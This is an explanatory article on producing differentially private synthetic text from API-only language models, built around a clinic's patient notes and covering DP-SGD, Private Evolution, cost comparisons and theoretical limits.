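# Differentially private synthetic text from language models that cannot be fine-tuned

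## What do differential privacy, synthetic text and API access mean?

Differentially private synthetic text is artificial text that resembles a collection of real documents, with a mathematical limit on how much it can reveal about any one of them. Organisations want it because they cannot share much of the text that would be most useful for research and for training language models, such as medical notes or support chats. The standard method is to fine-tune a language model on the real documents using a training algorithm that adds noise. Since 2023 researchers have also developed methods that only prompt the model, without changing it. This matters because many of the strongest models are available only as a paid service.

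Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visit notes, and a contractor is building software for it that sorts new notes by urgency. The contractor needs realistic notes to train the software. The clinic has an ordinary office computer and an account with a commercial language model, which it uses through an API (application programming interface) by sending a prompt and getting text back. The company that sells the service keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The 10,000 notes are called the private records, the commercial model is the generator, and the urgency sorter is the downstream model. The clinic wants a synthetic dataset of a few thousand notes about fictional patients, good enough to train the sorter nearly as well as the real notes would.

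### Why removing names is not enough

The clinic could delete names, dates and addresses and share the rest. The US health privacy law HIPAA permits this under its Safe Harbor rule, which lists 18 categories of identifier to remove. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such notes still reveal. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital, removed the identifiers with a standard tool, and trained a small language model to predict facts about the patients from the remaining text. The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For the patient's borough, it reached an AUC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the identifiers were left in. Most of the clues to where a patient lives were in the medical and incidental content, which is what makes a note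 worth sharing.

Jiang and colleagues then matched the guesses against a patient database. Their best attack had a 0.34% chance of picking out the right person, about 37 times the chance from guessing the most common values. This figure assumes that the attacker has a database of the whole patient population, which makes the attack easier, but also that he picks at random among the matching patients and knows nothing else about them, which makes it harder. At that rate, the attack would identify about 170 people in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records.

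Ordinary online text has the same weakness. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed the direct identifiers from profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and gave the profiles to language model agents with web search. The agents correctly named 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names they offered were right. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were easier targets than people who try to hide. The researchers judged that agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after partial redaction. Latanya Sweeney showed decades ago that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Identifying people has since become cheaper, costing one to four dollars a profile in these experiments.

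### Why synthetic text is not private by default

The clinic could instead ask the commercial model for 5,000 made-up notes without using any of its real ones. This exposes no patient, but nothing ties the output to this clinic's mix of complaints or its doctors' abbreviations. Even measuring how much such text differs from the real notes can be hard, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of the field.

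A language model can reproduce pieces of real notes that it was trained on or given in a prompt. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 primary-care notes. They prompted it with details that a billing clerk or a relative might know: name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice. The model reproduced a stretch of that patient's notes word for word in 95.9% of its outputs. Some of this copying is harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) were template phrases. The model reproduced very little when the prompt contained only public facts such as age and occupation.

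Those prompts targeted particular patients, which an attacker cannot do with a finished dataset. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured the remaining risk. They planted test records among film-review excerpts and news articles, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, had it write a synthetic dataset, and gave an attacker only that dataset. The attacker had to decide whether a given record had been in the training data (membership inference). The AUC was 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. The planted records each occurred several times, which makes them easier to detect than a note that occurs once. A record also had to occur eight times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself. Releasing text instead of a model therefore lowers the risk but sets no upper limit on it, and the clinic cannot know beforehand whose note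 will be exposed.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) supplies the ceiling. It is a property of the procedure that turns records into output, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the synthetic notes. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

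For the clinic, D is the full set of notes, D′ is the same set without one patient's note, and M is the whole process that turns the notes into the published dataset. S can be any outcome the patient might fear, such as the dataset mentioning a pregnant teacher with a rare blood disease. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. Together, ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

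The table shows what different values of ε mean in practice, leaving δ aside for now. It assumes that the feared outcome would have a 1% chance without the patient's note, and gives the highest chance it can have with the note included. The last two columns concern an attacker who already suspects that the note is in the data, and give the highest confidence he can reach after studying the output.

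| ε | e^ε | Outcome with a 1% chance without the note | Attacker who starts at 50% | Attacker who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | at most 2.7% | at most 73% | at most 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | at most 55% | at most 98% | at most 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. Mathematically, ε = 10 guarantees almost no protection. People who accept it are relying on real attackers being weaker than the one in the definition, who may know every other record and have vast computing power. A real attacker usually has only the released text. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating differentially private synthetic text through an API, reports results at ε = 1, 2 and 4.

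The other number, δ, is an allowance for failure. A procedure that published each note in full with probability 1/10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, and on average it would expose one of the clinic's patients. Chien and colleagues set δ to 1/n, where n is the number of records, which would be 1/10,000 for the clinic. Ponomareva and colleagues give the stricter example of 1/n^1.1, or about 0.00004 for the clinic.

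Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST warns that a vendor may promise customers that re-identification will be "impossible". The formula does not support that promise, because it only limits how much a probability can change. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, to help organisations judge such claims.

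### How a procedure meets the definition

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one record, but researchers define "differ" in different ways. Most mean that one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Some mean that one record is replaced with another, which amounts to a removal plus an addition. The same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition, so comparing two papers requires first checking which definition each uses. The privacy unit defines what counts as one record, for example a single note or everything from one patient.

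Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the result of a calculation. If the clinic counts the notes that mention migraine, adding or removing a note changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The total number of words in all notes has no such limit unless the clinic caps the length of each note. When the result f(D) is a list of numbers, the sensitivity is the largest straight-line distance between the lists for any two adjacent datasets D and D′: Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂.

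The Gaussian mechanism hides a change of that size by releasing f(D) plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σΔ. For ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough. Suppose 412 notes mention migraine. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00004, the standard deviation is about 9, so the clinic might publish 405 or 420, which is still useful. For a disease that occurs in only three notes, the noise would typically be larger than the count itself. Differential privacy therefore preserves common patterns far better than rare ones, and it works better on large datasets than on small ones.

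Privacy loss accumulates when a procedure reads the same records repeatedly, and composition rules are used to calculate the total. The simplest rule is to add up the ε values and the δ values, so ten counts at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 5. Tighter rules exist for long sequences. For a hundred counts at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, while advanced composition gives about 5.9 but adds 0.00001 to δ. When counts are made on separate groups of notes, each note affects only one count, so the total privacy loss is the largest loss from any single count.

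Post-processing does not weaken the guarantee. Once a result satisfies the definition, anyone can edit it, filter it, publish it or train a model on it, as long as they do not go back to the private records. The clinic's contractor could train fifty versions of the urgency sorter on the synthetic notes with the same privacy guarantee as if it had trained only one.

### What the clinic can reach, and what that permits

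The methods that work without training use embeddings to measure how close a synthetic note is to a real one. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, usually small, model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a note on a sprained ankle is closer to one on a twisted knee than to a letter about thyroid results. The clinic can compute embeddings on its own machine.

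Sometimes the holder of the data cannot freely read the records either. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Patients' phones could encrypt notes so that only a TEE running an agreed program can open them. In a federated setting, the records stay on the phones or in the clinics where they arose, and a central server receives only aggregates such as sums. Chien and colleagues observe that both arrangements restrict computing resources and operations on gradients, which tends to rule out training a large model even for a big company that owns one.

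The clinic's choice of method depends on how much access it has to the model. If it has the weights, it can use DP fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights along a gradient, the direction that makes the private text more probable under the model. DP fine-tuning limits each record's contribution to the gradient and adds noise, usually with an algorithm called DP-SGD. The model can then generate any amount of text with no further privacy loss, because generation is post-processing.

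Some models don't let users adjust their weights but do give them token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. DP inference places private notes in many parallel prompts, each with an instruction to write a similar text. It combines the resulting probabilities under differential privacy to choose one token, adds that token to every prompt, and repeats. Whoever runs the model can see the notes, because they are part of the prompts.

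The clinic's account returns only text, so Private Evolution is the only method left. The generator writes a pool of candidate notes from a generic prompt. Each private record counts as one vote for the candidate with the nearest embedding, and noise is added to the tally to protect privacy. For the next round, the generator writes variations on the candidates with the most votes. If the clinic computes the embeddings and the tally itself, no real note reaches the company that runs the model.

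According to Ponomareva and colleagues, all of these methods are built the same way. Each starts with a non-private method of generating text, then makes the repeated step that draws information from the real records differentially private.

| Method | Access it needs | Procedure without privacy | Step that reads the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | weights | fine-tuning | gradient |
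| DP inference | token probabilities | prompting with real examples | choice of the next token |
| Private Evolution | text only | repeated prompting and selection | selection of candidates |

With this recipe, composition adds up the privacy loss from each training step, token or voting round, and everything else is post-processing, which adds no further loss. The recipe also allows a rough forecast of quality, which Ponomareva and colleagues tie to how well the procedure works without privacy protection and how badly the noise distorts the one step it is added to. Private fine-tuning can teach a model a style of note it has never seen, but it adds noise to a gradient with millions of entries or more. Private Evolution adds noise to a short list of vote counts, which causes much less distortion, but the votes can only select notes that the generator could already write.

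## Why is fine-tuning with differential privacy often out of reach?

DP fine-tuning produces the best synthetic text when the data holder has enough records and computing power, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. The clinic can't use this method with its commercial account, which doesn't include access to the model's weights. It could fine-tune a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen, if it could pay for the hardware, but 10,000 notes might not be enough.

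### One step of DP-SGD

A training run with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) repeats the following step hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Draw a random batch of notes. Each note has the same chance of being included, independently of the others.
2. For each note i in the batch, compute its gradient gᵢ, a list with one number for every weight in training.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
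4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the expected batch size B and move the weights θ a small distance in the resulting direction: θ ← θ + (η/B)(Σ ḡᵢ + noise), where η is the learning rate.

A note about a very unusual case can produce a much larger gradient than the others, so without clipping the total has no fixed sensitivity. With clipping, one note can change the total by at most C, so adding the noise is a standard use of the Gaussian mechanism. The number σ is called the noise multiplier. Drawing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss of each step, because a note outside the batch cannot affect that step. The reduction is large when a batch contains one note in a thousand and much smaller when it contains nearly half of them.

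Clipping also makes each training step use more memory. Ordinary training software computes a batch's total gradient without computing each record's gradient separately, but DP-SGD needs the length of each record's gradient. In GPT-2-Large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights, one record's gradient takes up about 3 GB. Ten of them would nearly fill a 32 GB graphics processor (GPU), leaving little room for the model. The simplest remedy is to process a few records at a time and keep a running total, which takes longer.

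The batches also have to be large. The total noise added to a batch does not depend on the number of records in it, so averaging over more records dilutes the noise. When d weights are trained on batches of B records, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about σC√d/B, while the useful part can be no longer than C. Training can succeed even when the noise is longer, because noise partly cancels out over many steps, but less noise is better. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 4,096 records even for a small model.

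### Commercial fine-tuning services do not clip or add noise

Some API providers sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then prompt that copy. For the result to be differentially private, the provider would have to clip the gradients and add the noise. No provider offered this when Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) published *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, and Chien and colleagues wrote in 2026 that none did yet.

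The 2026 fine-tuning documentation from OpenAI, Google Cloud and AWS lists no settings for the clipping and noise that DP-SGD requires. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the settings for ordinary fine-tuning are the batch size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier for the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives a similar list for models including Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the size of the trainable add-on in place of the batch size. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters*, which covers models from several companies on Amazon Bedrock, gives a maximum batch size of 256 records for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, far below the thousands that DP-SGD usually needs. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, though it tells interested customers to ask.

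Customers often cannot fine-tune the newest models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

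The clinic could still fine-tune one of the available models without differential privacy and have it write synthetic notes, but this would give no privacy guarantee. Meeus and colleagues used essentially this set-up when they detected planted records from the synthetic text alone.

Uploading the notes is a separate obstacle. Even if a provider ran DP-SGD correctly, the guarantee would protect patients only from people who see the finished model or its output, not from the provider, which would hold the original notes. A clinic that already stores its records with the same cloud company might accept this, but one whose rules forbid sending notes to outsiders could not.

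API customers currently cannot fine-tune with DP, but the reason is commercial, and a provider could add the option to its service. Xie and colleagues mention that researchers used GPT-3, a proprietary model with 175 billion weights, to make differentially private synthetic text in 2022. Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had no access to the model.

### The cost for those who hold the weights

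Xie and colleagues compared the GPU time needed for DP fine-tuning with that needed for Aug-PE, their version of Private Evolution for text. In each round of Aug-PE, the generator writes one or more variations of each selected candidate. Both methods used the same GPT-2 models on Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory. The task was to generate 100,000 synthetic reviews with a privacy budget of ε = 1, using 1.9 million Yelp reviews as the private data. The table gives the GPU-hours.

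| Generator | DP fine-tuning | Writing the reviews afterwards | Aug-PE, one variation | Aug-PE, six variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 457 | 4 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 710 | 5 | 19 | 91 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1,764 | 7 | 27 | 139 |

For GPT-2-Large, Aug-PE was 66 times as fast as fine-tuning when it used one variation and 13 times as fast when it used six. The second ratio is fairer because Xie and colleagues used six variations for their main tests of text quality with GPT-2 models. Aug-PE's advantage also depends on how much text the user wants. Fine-tuning happens once, after which each further 100,000 reviews takes only seven hours, while Aug-PE's running time grows with the number of reviews. If the six-variation time kept rising at the same rate, fine-tuning would become the faster method at about 1.4 million reviews.

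The 1,764 hours would take 73 days on one GPU or about nine days on eight, and would cost around $3,500 at an assumed rent of two dollars per GPU-hour. Many hospitals could afford that, but GPT-2-Large is tiny by current standards, and a real project needs several runs to find good settings. Larger models are difficult even for well-equipped researchers. To save computing time, Tan and colleagues, who worked partly at Google, cut the batch from 4,096 records to 256 when they fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights.

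### Enclaves and phones

Training takes much more memory than generating text. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates. Generating text takes about 2 bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 GB for training and 16 GB for generating text, before counting intermediate results or separate gradients for each record.

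Intel's early enclaves, a type of trusted execution environment, had roughly 100 MB of protected memory and no GPU, which was too little to train any useful language model. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, can join the protected environment and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor. An organisation that has this hardware and the model's weights can in principle run DP-SGD inside an enclave. Chien and colleagues did not test how much enclaves restrict training, and they overstate the restriction for recent hardware.

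Training in an enclave is possible, but expensive and awkward. If patients' phones release their notes only to a program that everyone has agreed on, the developers must settle the training code in advance. They cannot look at the notes to find out why a run failed, and each new attempt uses more of the privacy budget. A training job spread over several GPUs also has to protect the traffic between them, which can slow it down.

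Phones face tighter limits, and as Tan and colleagues point out, user devices typically cannot fine-tune models with billions of weights. In federated training, a server sends the current weights to many phones, each phone computes an update from its own records, and the server receives only the total of these updates. With 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, every phone would have to download 16 GB and send back an update of the same size each round. The weights alone would exceed the memory of most phones. Companies do use federated training for much smaller models, such as those that predict the next word on a phone keyboard.

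Federated training also disrupts the random draw at the start of each DP-SGD step, because a phone may be off or in use when the server selects it. Other training algorithms, such as DP-FTRL, avoid this problem because they do not depend on random batches. There is no comparable fix for proprietary models, whose owners would have to put the weights on every phone, where users could copy them. Later methods for devices and enclaves avoid these problems by not training the large model.

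### Making private fine-tuning cheaper

Several techniques make private fine-tuning less demanding for those who hold the model's weights. Ghost clipping removes the need to store a separate gradient for each record. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, a record's gradient is G = Σₜ bₜaₜᵀ, where aₜ is the layer's input at token t and bₜ is the error signal passed back through the network. The squared length of G equals Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ·aₛ)(bₜ·bₛ), which the program can compute without forming G. It adds the squared lengths over all layers and takes the square root to get ‖gᵢ‖. Then it runs the backward calculation again with each record's loss multiplied by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. This needs close to the memory of ordinary training, but it adds a second backward pass and still requires large batches and long training runs.

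Parameter-efficient tuning trains only a small number of weights. The best-known form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the model and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) used LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights, training the equivalent of 20 million. Classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic text were up to 11 percentage points more accurate than those trained on text from full private fine-tuning. Without privacy, full fine-tuning often does better than LoRA, so LoRA's advantage with privacy probably comes from reducing the total noise. At σ = 1 and B = 4,096, the formula σC√d/B gives noise of about 22 times C for 8 billion weights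 and 1.1 times C for 20 million.

LoRA saves a lot of memory in training but little computing time. Tan and colleagues object that it does not make training much less demanding, because the calculation must still run backwards through the whole model. However, at 4 bytes per number, LoRA shrinks one record's gradient from 32 GB to 80 MB. A modern GPU can hold hundreds of gradients that size, though it must also hold the frozen model.

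Private tuning also takes skill. Kurakin and colleagues first got very poor results from prompt tuning, which trains only a short list of numbers placed in front of the input. The usual adjustments did not help, because the main cause was the starting values, which they replaced with small random numbers. They also had to stop the model from learning to predict the label in front of each example, because the noise in that part of the gradient made the model respond less well to labels later. A clinic without machine-learning staff would be unlikely to find either problem.

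Tan and colleagues instead made the generator small. Their system, CTCL, uses a model with 140 million weights and trains it mostly on public text, where no noise is necessary. A larger model first described 430 million web documents, and the small one learned to write a document from its description. This took about 24 hours on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, but only has to be done once. The team also sorted Wikipedia into 1,300 topics, each with ten keywords.

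The data holder then counts how many private records fall under each topic and adds noise to the counts. It also fine-tunes the small model on the private records to write each record from its topic's keywords, using a version of DP-SGD for 2,000 steps. Finally, the model writes new texts in the topic proportions given by the noisy counts.

The public preparation helps most when training adds noise for privacy. Tan and colleagues trained a downstream model on the synthetic text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. The preparation improved perplexity from 292 to 126 at ε = 1, but only from 49.3 to 48.4 without privacy. On medical abstracts at ε = 1, CTCL came within about two percentage points of a generator more than ten times its size in the downstream model's next-word accuracy. CTCL could also ease the federated problem, since its 140 million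 weights take up only 280 MB at 2 bytes each, though the experiments used data stored in one place.

The largest public demonstration of DP-SGD is VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports training it from scratch with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The run used 2,048 TPU chips and took 100,000 updates, with batches of about 518,000 sequences. For each update, every chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times. With such large batches, the noise in each averaged gradient was only about 4% of C by the same formula.

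Sinha and colleagues found no memorised training text in VaultGemma, but they found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested. VaultGemma was also much less capable than a non-private Gemma model of the same size, answering 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40%. Overall, it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Fine-tuning is easier than training from scratch because the model already writes well and only has to learn what is particular to the private records.

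### Too few records

With these techniques, the clinic could fine-tune an open model with LoRA on a rented GPU at a tolerable cost, if its rules allowed the notes on rented hardware. But its small dataset would still be a problem. Each of its 10,000 notes would have a 41% chance of being in any given batch of 4,096, so random sampling would add little privacy protection. By a standard approximation, the clinic would need a noise multiplier of about 18 to stay within ε = 4 and δ = 1/10,000 over 2,000 steps. A hospital group with a million notes could use a multiplier below 1. The clinic could reduce the noise by training for fewer steps, but the model would then learn less.

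Private training can fail badly on small datasets. Xie and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a small language model directly on medical abstracts. With 75,316 abstracts and ε = 4, the model predicted the next word correctly 34.1% of the time. With 2,000 abstracts, its accuracy was only 1.1%, although the same 2,000 gave 34.6% without added noise. A generator that already writes fluent text would not fail so completely, but it would learn little about what makes the clinic's notes different.

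## What can a private synthetic dataset do that a privately trained model cannot?

If the clinic trained its urgency sorter directly on the real notes with DP-SGD, it would have a private model that does one job. It could share the model freely, because the predictions are post-processing. But training a second model, or investigating why the first one fails, would require another private computation on the notes. People can decide how to use a synthetic dataset after the clinic has spent its privacy budget.

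### One payment instead of many

Suppose the clinic trains five models with ε = 1 each, for tasks such as sorting notes by urgency, suggesting billing codes and flagging missing follow-ups. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 5. The advanced composition formula that Ponomareva and colleagues give for k runs, √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1), yields about 19 with δ′ = 0.00001, because it improves on addition only for long sequences of small losses. A joint calculation of the noise in all the runs gives a smaller total than addition. The table assumes that each run behaves like one use of the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the joint calculation keeps the total δ at that value.

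| Training runs on the real notes | Total ε by addition | Total ε by joint calculation | Total ε if the runs use one synthetic dataset made with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 1 |

Training five models therefore causes less than five times the privacy loss of training one, but the loss still grows with each model. To keep five runs within the privacy budget of one, the clinic would have to add √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise to each. A hundred runs is realistic, since a contractor might try twenty combinations of settings for each of five models. If only the best model leaves the clinic, special selection rules can reduce the privacy loss from these trials, but not eliminate it.

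With synthetic notes, the contractor can use ordinary training software and any model, including one too large for DP-SGD. The clinic can also give the notes to ten other research groups. If the clinic made the notes by privately fine-tuning a model, it can delete that model afterwards so nobody can probe it with prompts.

All this holds only while nobody consults the private records again, and it is easy to consult them by accident. If the clinic makes three synthetic datasets and keeps the one whose sorter does best on real notes, that choice depends on the real notes and adds to the privacy loss. So does deleting synthetic notes that look too much like a real one. If the first dataset turns out badly, generating another from the private records also adds to the loss.

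For a single, known task, training a model privately on the real data should in theory work at least as well as training on synthetic data, because a synthetic dataset also has to serve unforeseen purposes. But Kurakin and colleagues found that sentiment classifiers trained on synthetic reviews often matched or beat classifiers trained privately on the real ones, probably because the generator added knowledge from its public training data.

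### Choosing settings with synthetic text

In 2023 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether synthetic text can also guide the choice of training settings. They trained sentiment classifiers on synthetic film reviews, using both BERT (a pre-trained language model) and a small neural network with no pre-training. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), ranked the resulting classifiers by accuracy on held-out synthetic reviews, and compared this ranking with accuracy on real reviews.

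With synthetic reviews from a LoRA-tuned generator at ε = 1, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.86 for BERT and 0.87 for the small network. With real reviews for both training and ranking, it was 0.96 and 0.92. For BERT, the agreement was much weaker among the best settings, which matter most. On an overlap score that puts 85% of its weight on the top quarter of the ranking, BERT scored 0.29, compared with 0.56 with real reviews. The weaker agreement did little harm because the settings in the top quarter all gave about 90% accuracy on real reviews.

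A good ranking doesn't mean the text is good. Reviews generated after full private fine-tuning at ε = 1 gave a rank correlation of 0.94 for BERT, higher than with LoRA, but the top quarter of those classifiers averaged only 79% accuracy. Both methods fine-tune the generator privately, so these figures may not apply to text from an API.

### Reading the data

Developers who train with DP on sensitive records often can't look at them. As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, they can't use the records for debugging, filter them or ask people to label them. Synthetic notes remove these restrictions. If the urgency sorter raises too many alarms, the contractor could read the synthetic notes it gets wrong and discover that doctors often list serious conditions they have ruled out, which he couldn't learn from the sorter's weights. He could then label a few hundred of these notes by hand and retrain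 the sorter. He could also cluster the notes by topic to see what patients come in for, which he couldn't learn from the weights either.

However, the synthetic notes are more reliable for reading than for calculating statistics. Ponomareva and colleagues state that no method for synthetic tables can guarantee to preserve a pattern it didn't measure, and the same applies to text. In Private Evolution, the votes measure only which candidates lie closest to the real notes in the embedding. If older patients in the synthetic notes receive lower doses of a drug, that link may come from the generator's general medical knowledge rather than from the clinic's real notes. Noise can also drown out the votes for rare topics, as it does with direct counts. A rare disease may disappear from the synthetic notes, or occur too often because the generator tends to write about it.

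Synthetic data also misstates how often common topics appear, and the analyst can't tell how large these errors are. In the earlier example, 412 of the 10,000 real notes, or 4.12%, mention migraine. Suppose the clinic makes 5,000 synthetic notes, and the method gets this share exactly right on average. The share in the synthetic dataset would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. A direct noisy count with ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

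The clinic can also publish the noise level with the direct count. An analyst then knows that the true number lies within about 18 of the published one with 95% probability. The analyst has no such range for the synthetic share, which also contains unknown biases from the generator, the embedding and the voting. Generating more synthetic notes reduces the chance variation but not the biases.

Standard statistical software treats every synthetic note as a real observation, so it overstates the certainty of its results. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that data good enough for general trends can give wrong results in hypothesis tests. They also cite interviews in which data experts from fields such as medicine and economics worried that the noise would lead to false conclusions. A sensible precaution is to look for patterns in the synthetic notes and reserve part of the privacy budget for checking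 the important ones with direct noisy counts.

### A mathematical limit

Better algorithms can't remove this problem entirely. In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, Ullman and Vadhan (2020) studied tables whose records each have d yes-or-no attributes, such as "mentions migraine" or "patient is over 60". A two-way marginal is the share of records with particular values in two columns, such as the share of patients who are over 60 and mention migraine. With 100 attributes there are 19,800 such shares. A computer can quickly add noise to each share and publish the list, which is accurate if there are enough records.

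Producing a synthetic table that matches all of these shares is much harder. Ullman and Vadhan proved that, if one-way functions exist, no differentially private algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee a synthetic table in which every two-way marginal is within a certain fixed error of the truth. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on their existence.

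The proof uses a deliberately hard table, in which each record contains a digitally signed message written in a redundant code. The code lets anyone check the signature through many tests that each involve only a few bits. All the real records pass these tests, and the marginals reflect this. A synthetic table with nearly the same marginals must therefore contain a row that passes most of the tests, and anyone can decode that row into a validly signed message. The algorithm has then either leaked a record from the original table or forged a signature on a new message, which is supposed to be infeasible. A list of noisy shares avoids this problem because it contains no rows.

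In the worst case, more data may not make a synthetic table much more accurate. According to *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021), the average error of directly released marginals can shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows. Under the same assumption, the error of an efficiently made synthetic table can't be guaranteed to shrink like any fixed power of n. These results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted.

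Most data, including real medical notes, are easier to handle than encoded signatures. *DPSyn* (2021), a report on a synthetic-data competition run by NIST, notes that efficient algorithms may still match two-way marginals (pairwise counts) well for many datasets that occur in practice. *Private sampling* (2021) explains that the task also becomes feasible if only most of the marginals have to be accurate. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms for sets of questions that overlap in sufficiently simple ways, such as the nested counts of the US Census. The clinic might therefore get a dataset in which every pairwise count is close to the true one, but no fast method can guarantee this for all possible data.

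### When the questions are known in advance

Direct queries have also outperformed synthetic data in experiments. In *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025) adapted Private Evolution to tables, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator. They had no suitable embedding for table rows, so they based the voting on the queries that the final table would be used to answer. They measured the distance between a real record x and a candidate c as Σᵢ |ψᵢ(x) − ψᵢ(c)|, where ψᵢ(x) is x's contribution to the answer to query i.

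The private data were New York taxi trips from January 2024. Without noise, the candidates came closer to the real trips over successive rounds. With differential privacy, Private Evolution did worse than two simple baselines. One measured each column privately and then filled in the columns independently. The other added noise to query answers and produced no synthetic data. Private Evolution did best with a single round, because further rounds used more of the privacy budget than their gains in accuracy justified.

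Swanberg and colleagues had Gemini write 131,000 records from only the column names and data types of a well-known census dataset, then fed the records into existing algorithms that combine public and private data. One of these algorithms, JAM, had the lowest error of the practical methods they tested. But JAM did equally well when they replaced Gemini's records with uniformly random ones, so JAM's accuracy came from its measurements of the private data. Gemini's records generally misrepresented the relationships between columns.

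This is only weak evidence about text. Researchers have refined private methods for tables over two decades, so a new method faces much stronger competition there. Text also has good embeddings, and neither baseline could write a clinical note. Gemini 1.0 Pro dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. Even with a better generator, if the clinic only wants to know how many notes mention migraine, a noisy count of the real notes takes less work and has a known error.

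### Private summaries of chat logs

An organisation that doesn't yet know what it wants to ask of its records can also publish private summaries of what they are about. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar chatbot conversations and has a language model describe each group. It protects users by instructing the model to leave out personal details and by publishing only large groups, but these measures give no formal privacy guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries.

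Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a differentially private alternative that works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding of each conversation, and find cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm.
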